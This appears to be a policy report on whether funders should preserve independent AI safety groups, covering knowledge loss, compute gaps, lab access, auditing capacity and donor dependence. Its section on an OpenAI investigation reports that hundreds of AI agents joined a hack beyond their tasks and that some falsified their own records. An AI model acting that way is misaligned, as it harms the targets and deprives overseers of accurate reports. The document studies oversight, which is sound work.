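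Judging what a lab has left out may be the hardest skill to replace. Collins found that laser scientists often answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing else, so they could seem open while holding back a great deal from visitors who didn't know what to ask. Collins got people to admit this only by asking detailed technical questions. A lab's safety report could likewise mislead outsiders without containing a false sentence. Someone who has run similar tests might notice that the report gives no results for a model with its safeguards removed, or that the lab tested an earlier version. A team would probably notice more than its members would separately, since they have worked on different systems. There is no direct evidence of how much this ability declines when a safety team splits up.

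### Scattered people can spread what they know

People who leave a group can teach others, and sometimes the world gains more than the group loses. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger studied an extreme case in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014). They compared US patenting in the research fields of chemists who had fled Nazi Germany for the United States with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others. To check that the émigrés hadn't just moved into fields that were about to boom, the researchers also used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, and again found a substantial increase.

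The émigrés mainly attracted new researchers to their fields and did not make the inventors already working there more productive. One experienced person can therefore create far more expertise than she carries with her, if she can recruit and teach openly. These gains are compatible with the lasting damage Waldinger found in the departments the scientists left.

When a group closes, its researchers can take their knowledge to other groups, which seriously weakens the argument that closure destroys irreplaceable knowledge. If ten researchers leave one nonprofit and join five others, each of the five may learn methods that it would never have picked up from papers. Some of those researchers may also be more useful in a better-run organisation. The main losses would be the old team's ways of working together and whatever the institution itself held. A funder should probably pay little to prevent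 this kind of closure if the remaining groups are healthy and hiring.

### What changes when a lab does the hiring

A researcher who joins a frontier lab keeps her skills and can teach her new colleagues, which could make the lab's products safer. Absorbing a group probably destroys less knowledge than closing it, especially if the lab keeps the team together.

But she may no longer be able to use that knowledge in public. The émigré chemists' influence shows up in patents, which anyone can read, but a safety researcher who finds a serious flaw in her lab's model might need permission to publish it. She is even less likely to be free to criticise the lab's safety report, although she now understands better than any outsider what it omits. The OpenAI employee's account of internal review and the drop in publications among researchers who left academia both suggest that labs restrict what researchers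 share. Neither shows how much safety knowledge the public loses as a result.

In the laser study, however, the British laboratory that helped the others most was a government defence establishment, which was well ahead of the universities and had the least to fear from sharing. University laboratories worried that larger rivals would take their ideas. A frontier lab with a comfortable lead might likewise share safety methods more freely than one in a close race. Either could still be reluctant to publicise faults in its own products.

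People who return from the labs, as Irving and METR's founder did, presumably bring back skills they could not have learned outside. But a returning researcher might still be bound by confidentiality, and would need to find new colleagues and rebuild access. After several years of working only on problems her employer chose, she might also be less likely to notice what it overlooked. This last effect is speculative and would be hard to measure, even in people who were trying to be honest about it.

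### Whether old know-how is still worth keeping

Technical knowledge about AI models goes out of date quickly, which lowers the value of preserving it. Knowledge of how a company responds to bad news from a tester probably stays useful longer, as does the ability to tell a real result from a bug.

Better records could also reduce the loss, a problem the Los Alamos weapons laboratory has had to take seriously. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes an AI chatbot called Terrier that lets staff question more than two million old documents and answers with results from the documents themselves. The project's manager said a person would need something like 2,000 years to catalogue the whole collection. The laboratory has also made more than 100 recordings of staff, many of them close to retirement, explaining what they know.

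Even so, a physicist there said that people need five to ten years to become truly productive in weapons design. Staff estimate that a new package of organised information saves each person who joins one warhead team 55 hours of searching, less than a week and a half of full-time work. The savings may grow because Terrier is new, though the laboratory's own magazine is unlikely to say much about its failures. But the Fogbank team could not have learned about the impurity from any search tool if nobody had ever written it down. Ron Cosimi, a former nuclear test director, said of the knowledge from the testing era that "now a lot of it is gone".

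AI safety groups can keep better records than a chemical plant could in the 1980s. Most of their work happens on computers, so they can easily save the code, the models' answers and the arguments between colleagues. If AI agents run the experiments, their logs will include failed attempts that a person would not have written up. A future AI assistant might find patterns in those logs that the original team missed. Nobody seems to have tested whether a new group could reproduce an old one's judgement from these records.

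A researcher could run that test cheaply. She could give one new team an established group's complete records and an AI assistant, give a second new team the same records and a month with the group's staff, and ask both to find flaws planted in a model. If the two teams did equally well, funders would have much less reason to pay to keep established teams together.

If a group is certain to close, a funder could pay the staff for another three months to record their failed experiments, introduce their contacts to other groups and hand over their unpublished tests. That would cost about a quarter of the group's annual budget. The material would need to go to another independent group, because the tests would lose most of their value if a lab obtained them.

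## How the compute gap affects both the loss and the value of independent groups

Frontier labs have far more computing power than anyone outside them, and they decide who may examine their best systems. This compute gap could make independent groups harder to replace, because an old group's tests and records are of little use to a new group that can't run the tests on a current model. It could also make independent groups less worth keeping, because a group that can't reach current systems may not find much when it is needed.

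### Chips, models and data

Money can close only part of the gap. A donor can buy chips for an independent group, but only the company that built a closed model can let the group study the model's internals or see how people use it.

The shortage of chips is severe. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models (roughly, the most capable or influential ones) in 2024, and that none are known to have come from academia. It also cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers. The typical respondent could use about four graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computing power online.

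Those figures are two years old, but newer evidence is similar. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from three leading conferences on natural language processing. Among the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, only 11.7% used nine or more. Chips had improved a lot, and the median paper's hardware had a top speed about 14 times higher in 2025 than in 2020. But Allen and Taufer report that the computing power used to train notable models doubles roughly every five months, which would mean a 4,000-fold increase in five years. The comparison is loose because the total for a training run also depends on how long it lasts, but typical academic hardware has still fallen far behind.

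Labs don't give most of their own computing power to safety either. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed that the public should be able to track how labs divide their computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that this estimate relies on best-effort labels for one week. A large training run that week, or a different view of what counts as safety, could have changed it considerably. For comparison, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years.

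Six per cent of a frontier lab's research compute is still a large amount by outside standards. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If we assume half of that went to research and development, 6% of that half would be about $167 million in three months. That is more than Resolution's whole $160 million grant, which also has to pay for salaries.

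Anyone can pay to query a released model, but outsiders find it much harder to examine the model's internal computations, test it with its safeguards off, or see a version the company hasn't released. Even paid access depends on the company's terms. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a product's answers for users who appeared to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Such a policy would particularly concern safety testers, because testing a secretly weakened model provides little evidence about the model everyone else is using.

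Data on real use may be the hardest part of the gap to close. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists data that companies hold and outsiders generally don't, including conversation logs, safety incident reports and internal test results. Outsiders have to rely on press reports of incidents and a few collections of old chat logs. A university could have 10,000 GPUs and still not know how often a chatbot gives its users dangerous advice.

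### What companies study and what they neglect

Strauss and colleagues compared companies' research with that of universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and used an AI model to help identify the 1,178 that dealt with safety and reliability. They credited each institution on a joint paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

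The companies were much more influential, if citations are a good guide. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. Their lead came mainly from research on alignment and model testing, most of it on models before release. Research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. The citation counts probably understate the companies' lead, because the data omit about 13,000 citations to one OpenAI paper.

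Safety as a whole made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with 12% of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues were more concerned about what happens after a company releases a model, so they searched titles and abstracts for words related to particular risks and uses.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
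| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

Since the universities published 2.3 times as many papers overall, a ratio near 2.3 on a subject means that companies and universities devoted about the same share of their papers to it. By that standard, companies neglected misinformation and medicine. They devoted a larger share than universities did to factual and coding errors, which customers notice. The shares differed little on persuasion and flattery, and none of the papers from either group dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

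Universities didn't fill these gaps very well. All the high-risk subjects together made up about 6% of their papers, compared with 4% of the companies'. The study's keyword search was crude. For medicine, it used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could easily miss a paper about diagnosis. The study also left out nonprofits such as Redwood, and many of the subjects it covered have little to do with catastrophic risk.

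Still, it is some evidence that companies and outsiders choose different questions, which is one of the claims behind the argument for a premium. But if universities neglect these subjects because they lack the data, paying a premium to preserve more university groups won't help much unless somebody also gives them the data.

### Whether a closed group could afford to come back

Suppose a funder closes a group and wants to restart it two years later. If the compute used in frontier training runs doubles every five months, it grows by a factor of 2^(24/5), or about 28, in that time. A group that used to run experiments 1% as large as a frontier training run would need about 28 times as much compute to reach 1% again. After three years, it would need about 147 times as much.

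The growth rate is uncertain. Gan calculates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. At that rate, spending would rise 16-fold in two years. Gan treats this as a fast case, and spending isn't the same as computing power. Still, most independent groups couldn't come close to affording a 16-fold increase.

This is a weaker reason to keep the group open than it looks, because the group would have faced the same growth if it had stayed open. The computing power of its original chips would have fallen by a factor of 28 relative to the frontier, and someone would have had to pay for new chips. Rising compute makes frontier work more expensive for old and new groups alike. It makes closure harder to reverse only if staying open gives a group something a newcomer can't buy, such as practice at running large experiments or a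 lab's trust.

Absorption could also be harder to reverse because a researcher who has spent three years at a lab with thousands of GPUs may not want to return to a group with four. The wider the compute gap grows, the more she would have to give up. Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters to researchers, but strong models and plentiful compute are among the usual reasons for joining a lab.

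The cost of re-entry also doesn't have to rise with frontier compute. It depends on how much computing power the work needs and the price of that power. Suppose the price of a given amount of computing halves every two years. After two years, a group that must keep pace with 28-fold growth in compute needs 14 times its old budget, while a group whose experiments stay the same size needs half its old budget.

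Much safety research is closer to the cheaper case. A group testing how a finished model behaves pays for the questions it asks and the answers it gets, while the lab has already paid for the training. A new group would normally pay the same price as an old one. The cost could still rise if tests of AI agents get longer, but it wouldn't automatically rise 28-fold.

Open-weight models also help. Their developers publish the numbers that a model learned in training, called weights or parameters, so anyone can download the model and study its internals or remove its safeguards. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* that the open-weight Llama models were the most used in papers on foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models.

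A large open-weight model can still be too big for a typical academic to run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Four 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold 320, so the researcher would need at least 13 and would probably rent 16. At an assumed price of $3 an hour per GPU, a month of continuous use would cost about $35,000. That is a lot for someone with no cloud budget, but a funder could pay it without keeping a whole institution open for years.

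Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, so outsiders may find compute harder to rent later.

The 28-fold figure therefore applies mainly to groups that train or substantially modify models near the frontier. A new group that tested released models or studied open-weight ones would be held back mainly by a lack of people, skills and trust. But companies decide whether to sell access to their models and whether to release weights. If they stopped releasing capable open-weight models, research on model internals would become much harder to restart.

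### What more computing power buys

People can also do influential research with modest hardware. Chen and colleagues collected 13,921 papers from 2020 to 2025, of which 5,360 gave both the type and number of GPUs. They measured each paper's computing capability by multiplying the number of GPUs in its largest reported set-up by the chips' top speed. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by this measure had 84% to 90% of the total capability but only 27% to 32% of the citations.

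After they adjusted for differences in topic, year, conference and team size, a tenfold increase in computing capability went with a rise of about 3.5 percentile points in citation rank among papers from the same year on the same topic. That is the difference between ranking at the 50th percentile and ranking between the 53rd and 54th. Adding computing capability to the statistical model increased the share of variation in citation rank that it explained by less than half a percentage point.

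Hao and colleagues found more mixed results. They studied 5,889 papers on foundation models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs. Citations correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs, but more strongly with total processing speed. At one conference that publishes its rejected papers, rejected papers used less computing power on average than accepted ones, though the two groups overlapped heavily.

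Both studies depend on what people chose to report. Hao and colleagues could find the number of GPUs in only about a sixth of papers. They also compared 140 papers with survey answers from the first authors, and found that 46% of those authors had used more GPUs than the paper showed. Chen and colleagues warn that papers based only on paid access to commercial models may report no GPUs at all, although the work relies heavily on the vendor's computing power.

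A bigger problem is that researchers choose questions they have the resources to study. If someone drops a project that needs 1,000 GPUs and publishes a good paper using four, the studies include only the second project. Differences among papers that used a few GPUs or a few dozen are also weak evidence about the difference between a university and a lab with 100,000. Neither study focused on safety research or measured whether the work prevented any harm.

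The results give funders a reason not to judge an independent group by how much compute it has, but they don't show that the group could find a flaw that appears only in the largest models.

### Harder to replace and less useful to keep

The compute gap can weaken the argument for preserving a group even as it makes the group harder to replace. For example, the invented group from earlier costs 10 per period and is worth 6 now. Next period it will be worth 40 if a serious need appears, which has a probability of 0.2. With the option to stop, keeping it is worth 2.

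Suppose a replacement would also cost 10 to run but deliver only 40% of the original's emergency value, or 16. Closing the group now and replacing it if necessary is then worth 1.2 (0.2 × (16 − 10)), so keeping the original is better by 0.8. If the compute gap grows until no newcomer could catch up, closing the group is worth nothing and keeping it is better by 2.

But the same gap might reduce what the original group could do in an emergency. If its emergency value falls from 40 to 32, keeping it is worth only 0.4 (−4 + 0.2 × 22), half the previous advantage, even though the group is now impossible to replace. A fall of more than 15%, to below 34, would outweigh the effect of making the group irreplaceable. If the value falls below 30, the funder should close the group.

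The real numbers could be very different, but the two effects will often go together. Research that needs near-frontier training runs is hard for a newcomer to start and for an existing independent group to continue. Research that needs only a few GPUs is easier to continue, but a shortage of chips wouldn't stop someone else from restarting it.

A shortage of chips is therefore a weak reason to pay a large premium, but access to a lab's unreleased models can be a better one. If a lab lets one group examine these models and would take years to trust another, that group is both useful and hard to replace. However, its value comes from an agreement that the lab could end, so a funder would be paying to preserve something the lab partly controls.

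### Whether private research has made outside work ineffective

Some people go further and ask whether the labs' secrecy has already made independent technical research ineffective. Labs have stopped publishing many details of how they build their best models, so outsiders study older or smaller systems, and their results may not hold for newer designs. Outsiders may also spend months rediscovering what a lab learned and never published. On this view, a premium for preserving independent groups would keep researchers working on problems that no longer matter much.

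The premise about secrecy has some support. Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies and universities published fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. Anthropic has long held that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems, and it now says the same about research on AI's effects on security, the economy and society. This belief could be correct, even though it is convenient for a company that hires safety researchers.

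The harm secrecy does to outside researchers depends partly on how far behind it leaves them. Redwood guesses that a lab employee's private knowledge is worth about 2.5 months of foresight, which suggests a real handicap, but not one that would make most outside work useless. For example, a study of how models learn to deceive their testers could still be valuable 2.5 months late. Outsiders' shortage of computing power adds to this handicap.

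Researchers can also study some questions in very small models, such as how a model represents more concepts than it has room to keep separate. Some of the lessons will probably carry over to large models, but nobody knows how many. A lab could help settle this by taking 20 published methods that outsiders developed on small models, trying them on its newest model, and reporting how many still worked. If only one or two did, the argument that outside work is ineffective would look much stronger.

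The argument also applies to the labs' own staff. A safety researcher at OpenAI can't normally examine Anthropic's unreleased models. If every independent researcher joined a single lab, they would understand that lab's systems much better but would know no more about other labs' systems than before.

Outsiders can sometimes get access to private research without joining a lab. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR received the data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the increase came from AI's help. Nobody could have made that estimate with much confidence from public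 information alone.

The claim that outside work is ineffective therefore seems too broad. It is most convincing for research that depends on knowing how a lab trained its newest model, and much less convincing for testing released models or checking a company's public claims. A funder could reasonably pay a premium to a group with good access but not to one whose methods worked only on outdated systems.

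### Public computing, a research commons and deeper access

Governments can give outsiders more computing power. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that provides researchers with computing power and other help, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years as a pilot. Allen and Taufer report that in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run the permanent version. At its second-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic would spend $35 million on compute and infrastructure in about 14 hours. The award is for an operations centre, so it doesn't reflect all the computing power researchers will get, but a public programme on this scale clearly won't match what a frontier lab has.

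Public computing doesn't need to match a lab's to be useful. A researcher who could borrow 16 GPUs for a month could study many models that won't fit on four. Public computing also frees researchers from depending on a lab's goodwill, although it makes them depend on the government's. One of the main US programmes for sharing research computers has funding only until 2027. The benefits may also go mostly to places that already have resources. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of shared national computers and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

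Konwinski wants something much larger, a research commons where people from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would contribute. He accepts that its budget wouldn't match those of the largest labs, but thinks scarcity could push its researchers towards methods the labs had overlooked.

A commons would have to keep growing to stay near the frontier. If it began with a cluster a tenth the size of the largest lab's and never expanded, while the lab's computing power grew 28-fold over two years, the commons would end up with less than half of one per cent as much computing power as the lab. A donor who wanted to make only one payment would probably do better to fund smaller experiments.

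Bringing many researchers together would also weaken some of the benefits of separate groups. They might use the same models and software, and so miss the same flaws, and a budget cut could stop all their work at once. If the commons trained powerful models and released them openly, it could make misuse easier. Konwinski takes that danger seriously but thinks broad participation is the better way to find and correct mistakes. For safety research alone, a commons that ran and tested existing models would avoid some of the danger and cost much less.

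Deeper access to the labs' own models needs far fewer new chips and can also provide internal data, but the lab keeps control. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

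Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, since rivals could use details of how a lab speeds up its research. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. They at least know this because METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although Chan and Huamani note that AI companies have given it free access to their models.

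Anthropic says it will go further by placing evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would check safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the division of computing power. This would give outsiders much of what they now lack. But the plan is voluntary, so Anthropic can drop it, and evaluators who work inside a company for a long time may become less willing to criticise it.

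Another proposal would let outside researchers read a lab's private work under a confidentiality agreement. This could prevent duplicated effort with little burden on the lab. It would suit few academics, because they need to publish. Each additional reader would also increase the risk of a leak.

Strauss and colleagues propose a more formal system for sharing data on real use. They compare it to the rules for reporting trades in financial markets. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand what they needed. Companies and researchers would get some legal protection for taking part. The samples would have to protect users' privacy, which might remove some of the details researchers most wanted.

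Most independent safety groups probably need access to models and data more than they need a very large cluster. A few million dollars can pay for a lot of computing on open-weight models, but a donation can't buy the right to inspect a closed one. Standard rules for access would also make it easier to replace a group that shut down, because a qualified newcomer could apply for the access its predecessor had. Since such rules would make each group more useful and its loss easier to reverse, a funder might do more good by helping to establish them than by paying a large premium to the few groups that labs already trust.

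## Whether independent groups would be able to act when needed

An option is worth something only if its holder can use it. A funder might keep a group alive for five years and then find, when it needs help, that the staff are busy, that the lab won't let them in, or that they're afraid of upsetting a donor. Let q now be the chance that a preserved group is both usable and independent when someone calls on it, rather than the quality of a replacement, as in the rebuilding formula. If q is 0.5, the funder should expect only half of the emergency value it thought it was protecting.

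Nobody has measured q, but several events in 2026 bear on it.

### What would bring the call

Independent groups would most obviously be needed after a serious incident. Investigators would have to get in quickly, before records disappear, and would need either the lab's consent or the legal power to act without it. Such investigations may be needed more often now. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force told labs to report rogue behaviour by their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

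Independent groups have more time to respond to a disputed safety claim, but they usually need deeper access to data. METR's 11-week review of how fast Anthropic was improving its models was close to such a case.

A lab's main safety agenda might also fail. People would then want researchers who had spent years on a different approach. Those researchers would need little access at first, but they would have had to continue their work while the lab, and probably most funders, thought they were wrong.

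A law could also require outside audits. The demand would come with plenty of notice, but from every large developer at once.

### The investigation at OpenAI

The best evidence on q comes from the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models were responsible. Eight days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess how the models had behaved. The security company CrowdStrike was already helping OpenAI check what the models had done on the companies' networks. OpenAI chose the two research groups itself and asked them to take part (Fortune, 2026).

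According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigation team had only three members: two METR staff and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who worked under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's own inquiry and planned fixes were adequate.

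Excluding OpenAI's own inquiry seriously limited the investigation, because much of an outside investigator's value comes from checking a lab's account of itself. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's 37-page report before it came out on 26 August, the same day as their own 91-page report.

The access also fell short of METR's own standard. On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR described what such an investigation should involve. The table compares The Decoder's summary of that description with what the investigators got.

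| What METR wanted | What the investigators had |
| --- | --- |
| To run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part, but not of the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and said its own researchers couldn't use |
| Complete transcripts, or a way to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, holding by their estimate a little over 90% of the activity they were studying |
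| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| To search training data for similar incidents | Nothing, since training was outside the agreed scope |

The investigators got most of those transcripts only because they kept asking. They began with about 80 that OpenAI had selected, received some 200 more, and told OpenAI that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. During the second visit they worked out that the whole set contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the calculation, put the share at roughly 30%, and invited them back to see a much fuller set. They learned only then that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records, which they would have missed if they had stopped after the planned two days.

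OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR stated that OpenAI had cut nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text noted it. The investigators also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on drafts.

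METR acknowledged the pressure this created in a footnote. It wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it had worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though METR stood by its substantive conclusions. Few organisations would admit this, and it is probably the most useful sentence in the document for estimating q.

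The investigators disclosed much that a group simply protecting OpenAI would have left out. They reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that agents often recognised that what they were doing was outside their task. They also acknowledged that they had relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the models under investigation, and that they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. Some readers concluded that nobody should call a report independent if its subject can redact it, and one pointed out that OpenAI could decline to invite the same people next time. These readers are right about the incentives but too dismissive of the result.

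The speed is also encouraging. The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI 16 days after the period they studied ended, and published four weeks later. No funder could have built a replacement for METR in 16 days. But the investigators needed OpenAI's help to work that fast. OpenAI raised the team's limit on model use from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute. A donor could have covered the $400,000, but only OpenAI could raise the limit or supply the transcripts.

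The investigation therefore shows that outside groups can be useful when a lab wants them involved, but it provides little evidence about what would happen after an incident that a lab wanted to hide.

### Auditors for six companies

Demand for outside checks is about to rise. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have said that by 31 December 2026 each will set up its own model safety team and "hire an external auditor", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

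Under that wording, a company could hire a consultancy that reports privately to its managers. METR takes no payment for its assessments, so a lab could not hire it as an auditor on its usual terms. The groups with the strictest rules may be the hardest to fit into this arrangement.

Congress could add much more demand. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of them law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The version introduced in July would have required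 large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, but the sponsors have since revised the bill.

People disagree about whether enough auditors exist. In March 2024 the NTIA, a US government agency, wrote in *Ecosystem Requirements* that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind AI innovation. A commentary in Fortune (2026) accepted that most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies, but argued that technical talent isn't what's lacking, and pointed to organisations like METR. The complaints in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) are partly about short testing windows and limited access, which hiring more people wouldn't fix. One expert told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

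A rough calculation suggests that a small number of audit teams could handle the field's routine work, but that they would need a lot of free time to be available in an emergency. Suppose six companies each have one 11-week review a year, and five of them also each release four models a year that need a four-week check apiece. That comes to 146 weeks of work. Four teams working 45 weeks a year could do it, and each would be busy 81% of the time. If their busy weeks fell at random, all four would be busy about 43% of the time, so often no team would be free in an emergency. With six teams, all would be busy 2.5% of the time.

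The numbers are invented, and the problem is worse in practice because real releases bunch together. But they suggest that a funder who wants help in an emergency has to pay a premium for two teams that look unnecessary in an ordinary month. METR's summer shows how little spare capacity there already is. Its staff were at OpenAI for the third time on 15 and 16 August, in about the same week that Anthropic began sending it data for the other review.

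The six teams would also have to be free of conflicts of interest. A group that advised a lab on its safety methods would be checking its own advice if it later audited that lab. Former lab employees, whom Coefficient Giving is encouraging to start new organisations, may still own shares in the company they left. Excluding everyone with a past link to a lab would remove many of the people who understand the models best, so an auditor probably needs to sell any shares and disclose any other links.

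Government bodies could do some of this work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that one proposed framework would require building a private auditing industry from scratch. It suggested that, with only about five frontier labs, government-run assessments might be faster and more independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* instead favours a mixture of for-profit and nonprofit auditors, partly so that the public needn't rely entirely on the government's expertise and agility. Both have a point, but government assessors also need staff, and Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, has said that the British and American institutes have struggled to keep theirs. If government evaluators took over the routine checks, independent groups might have more time for emergencies, or they might lose their best people to the government.

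### Money that rises and falls with the labs

A group can have available staff and good access and still hold back because of who funds it. Ben Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2025 that over half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from one foundation, Good Ventures, through what is now Coefficient Giving. Many groups got roughly 80% of their budgets from it. Good Ventures had also recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks. Each of those decisions may have been right, but the groups affected had few other funders to turn to.

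That money comes mostly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The next wave may come from shares in the labs. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The figure comes from an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together hold about $370 billion in charitable assets. If they gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion. Most of it would presumably go to other causes, but even 5% of it would be nearly twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

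The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year and has hired a senior Coefficient Giving grantmaker to lead its work on AI and disease. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and other employees have pledged shares that the company has promised to match. Transformer valued the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. At a valuation of $850 billion, the pledges would be worth about $85 billion. The founders' pledges don't appear to be legally binding.

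The Next Web argues that if AI shares fell, the budget for checking AI would shrink just as the case for checking it grew stronger. That depends on why the shares fell. If investors sold because progress had stalled, the need for safety work would probably fall too, and the smaller budget might be enough. A fall caused by a serious accident would be worse, because outside investigators would be in demand while their donors were poorer. If shares soared because the models had become much more powerful, both the need for safety work and the money for it would rise.

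A crash wouldn't necessarily leave the field poorer than it is today. Halving Ransohoff's $370 billion would still leave $18.5 billion a year at the same rate of giving. A crash would mainly endanger groups that expand on the promise of money and then don't get it. This happened in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, whose money came from a cryptocurrency exchange, offered large grants for AI safety and then collapsed with the exchange that same year. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the new money will appear, or when, though it is helping its grantees grow in preparation.

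Losing a donor's goodwill may be a bigger risk to an independent group than a fall in the donor's wealth. Suppose a group with a $10 million grant is about to publish a finding that would cut a lab's share price by 5%. If its donor's giving fell by the same proportion, the group would lose $500,000, which would be unpleasant but survivable. It would be far worse if the donor took offence and withdrew the whole grant. The donor might be a former colleague who sincerely believes the lab is the world's best hope. Even without a threat, the group might choose a gentler title or spend another three months checking the finding.

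Berger told the news site Semafor that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He argued that building guardrails is a natural job for philanthropy because governments move more slowly and "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." The Redwood grant supports his argument. Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI needed investigators, and no government programme had a comparable team ready. But the money came overwhelmingly from Facebook shares, so the investigation doesn't show how a group would behave towards OpenAI if OpenAI's shares were paying its salaries.

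### How the AI Safety Fund changed hands

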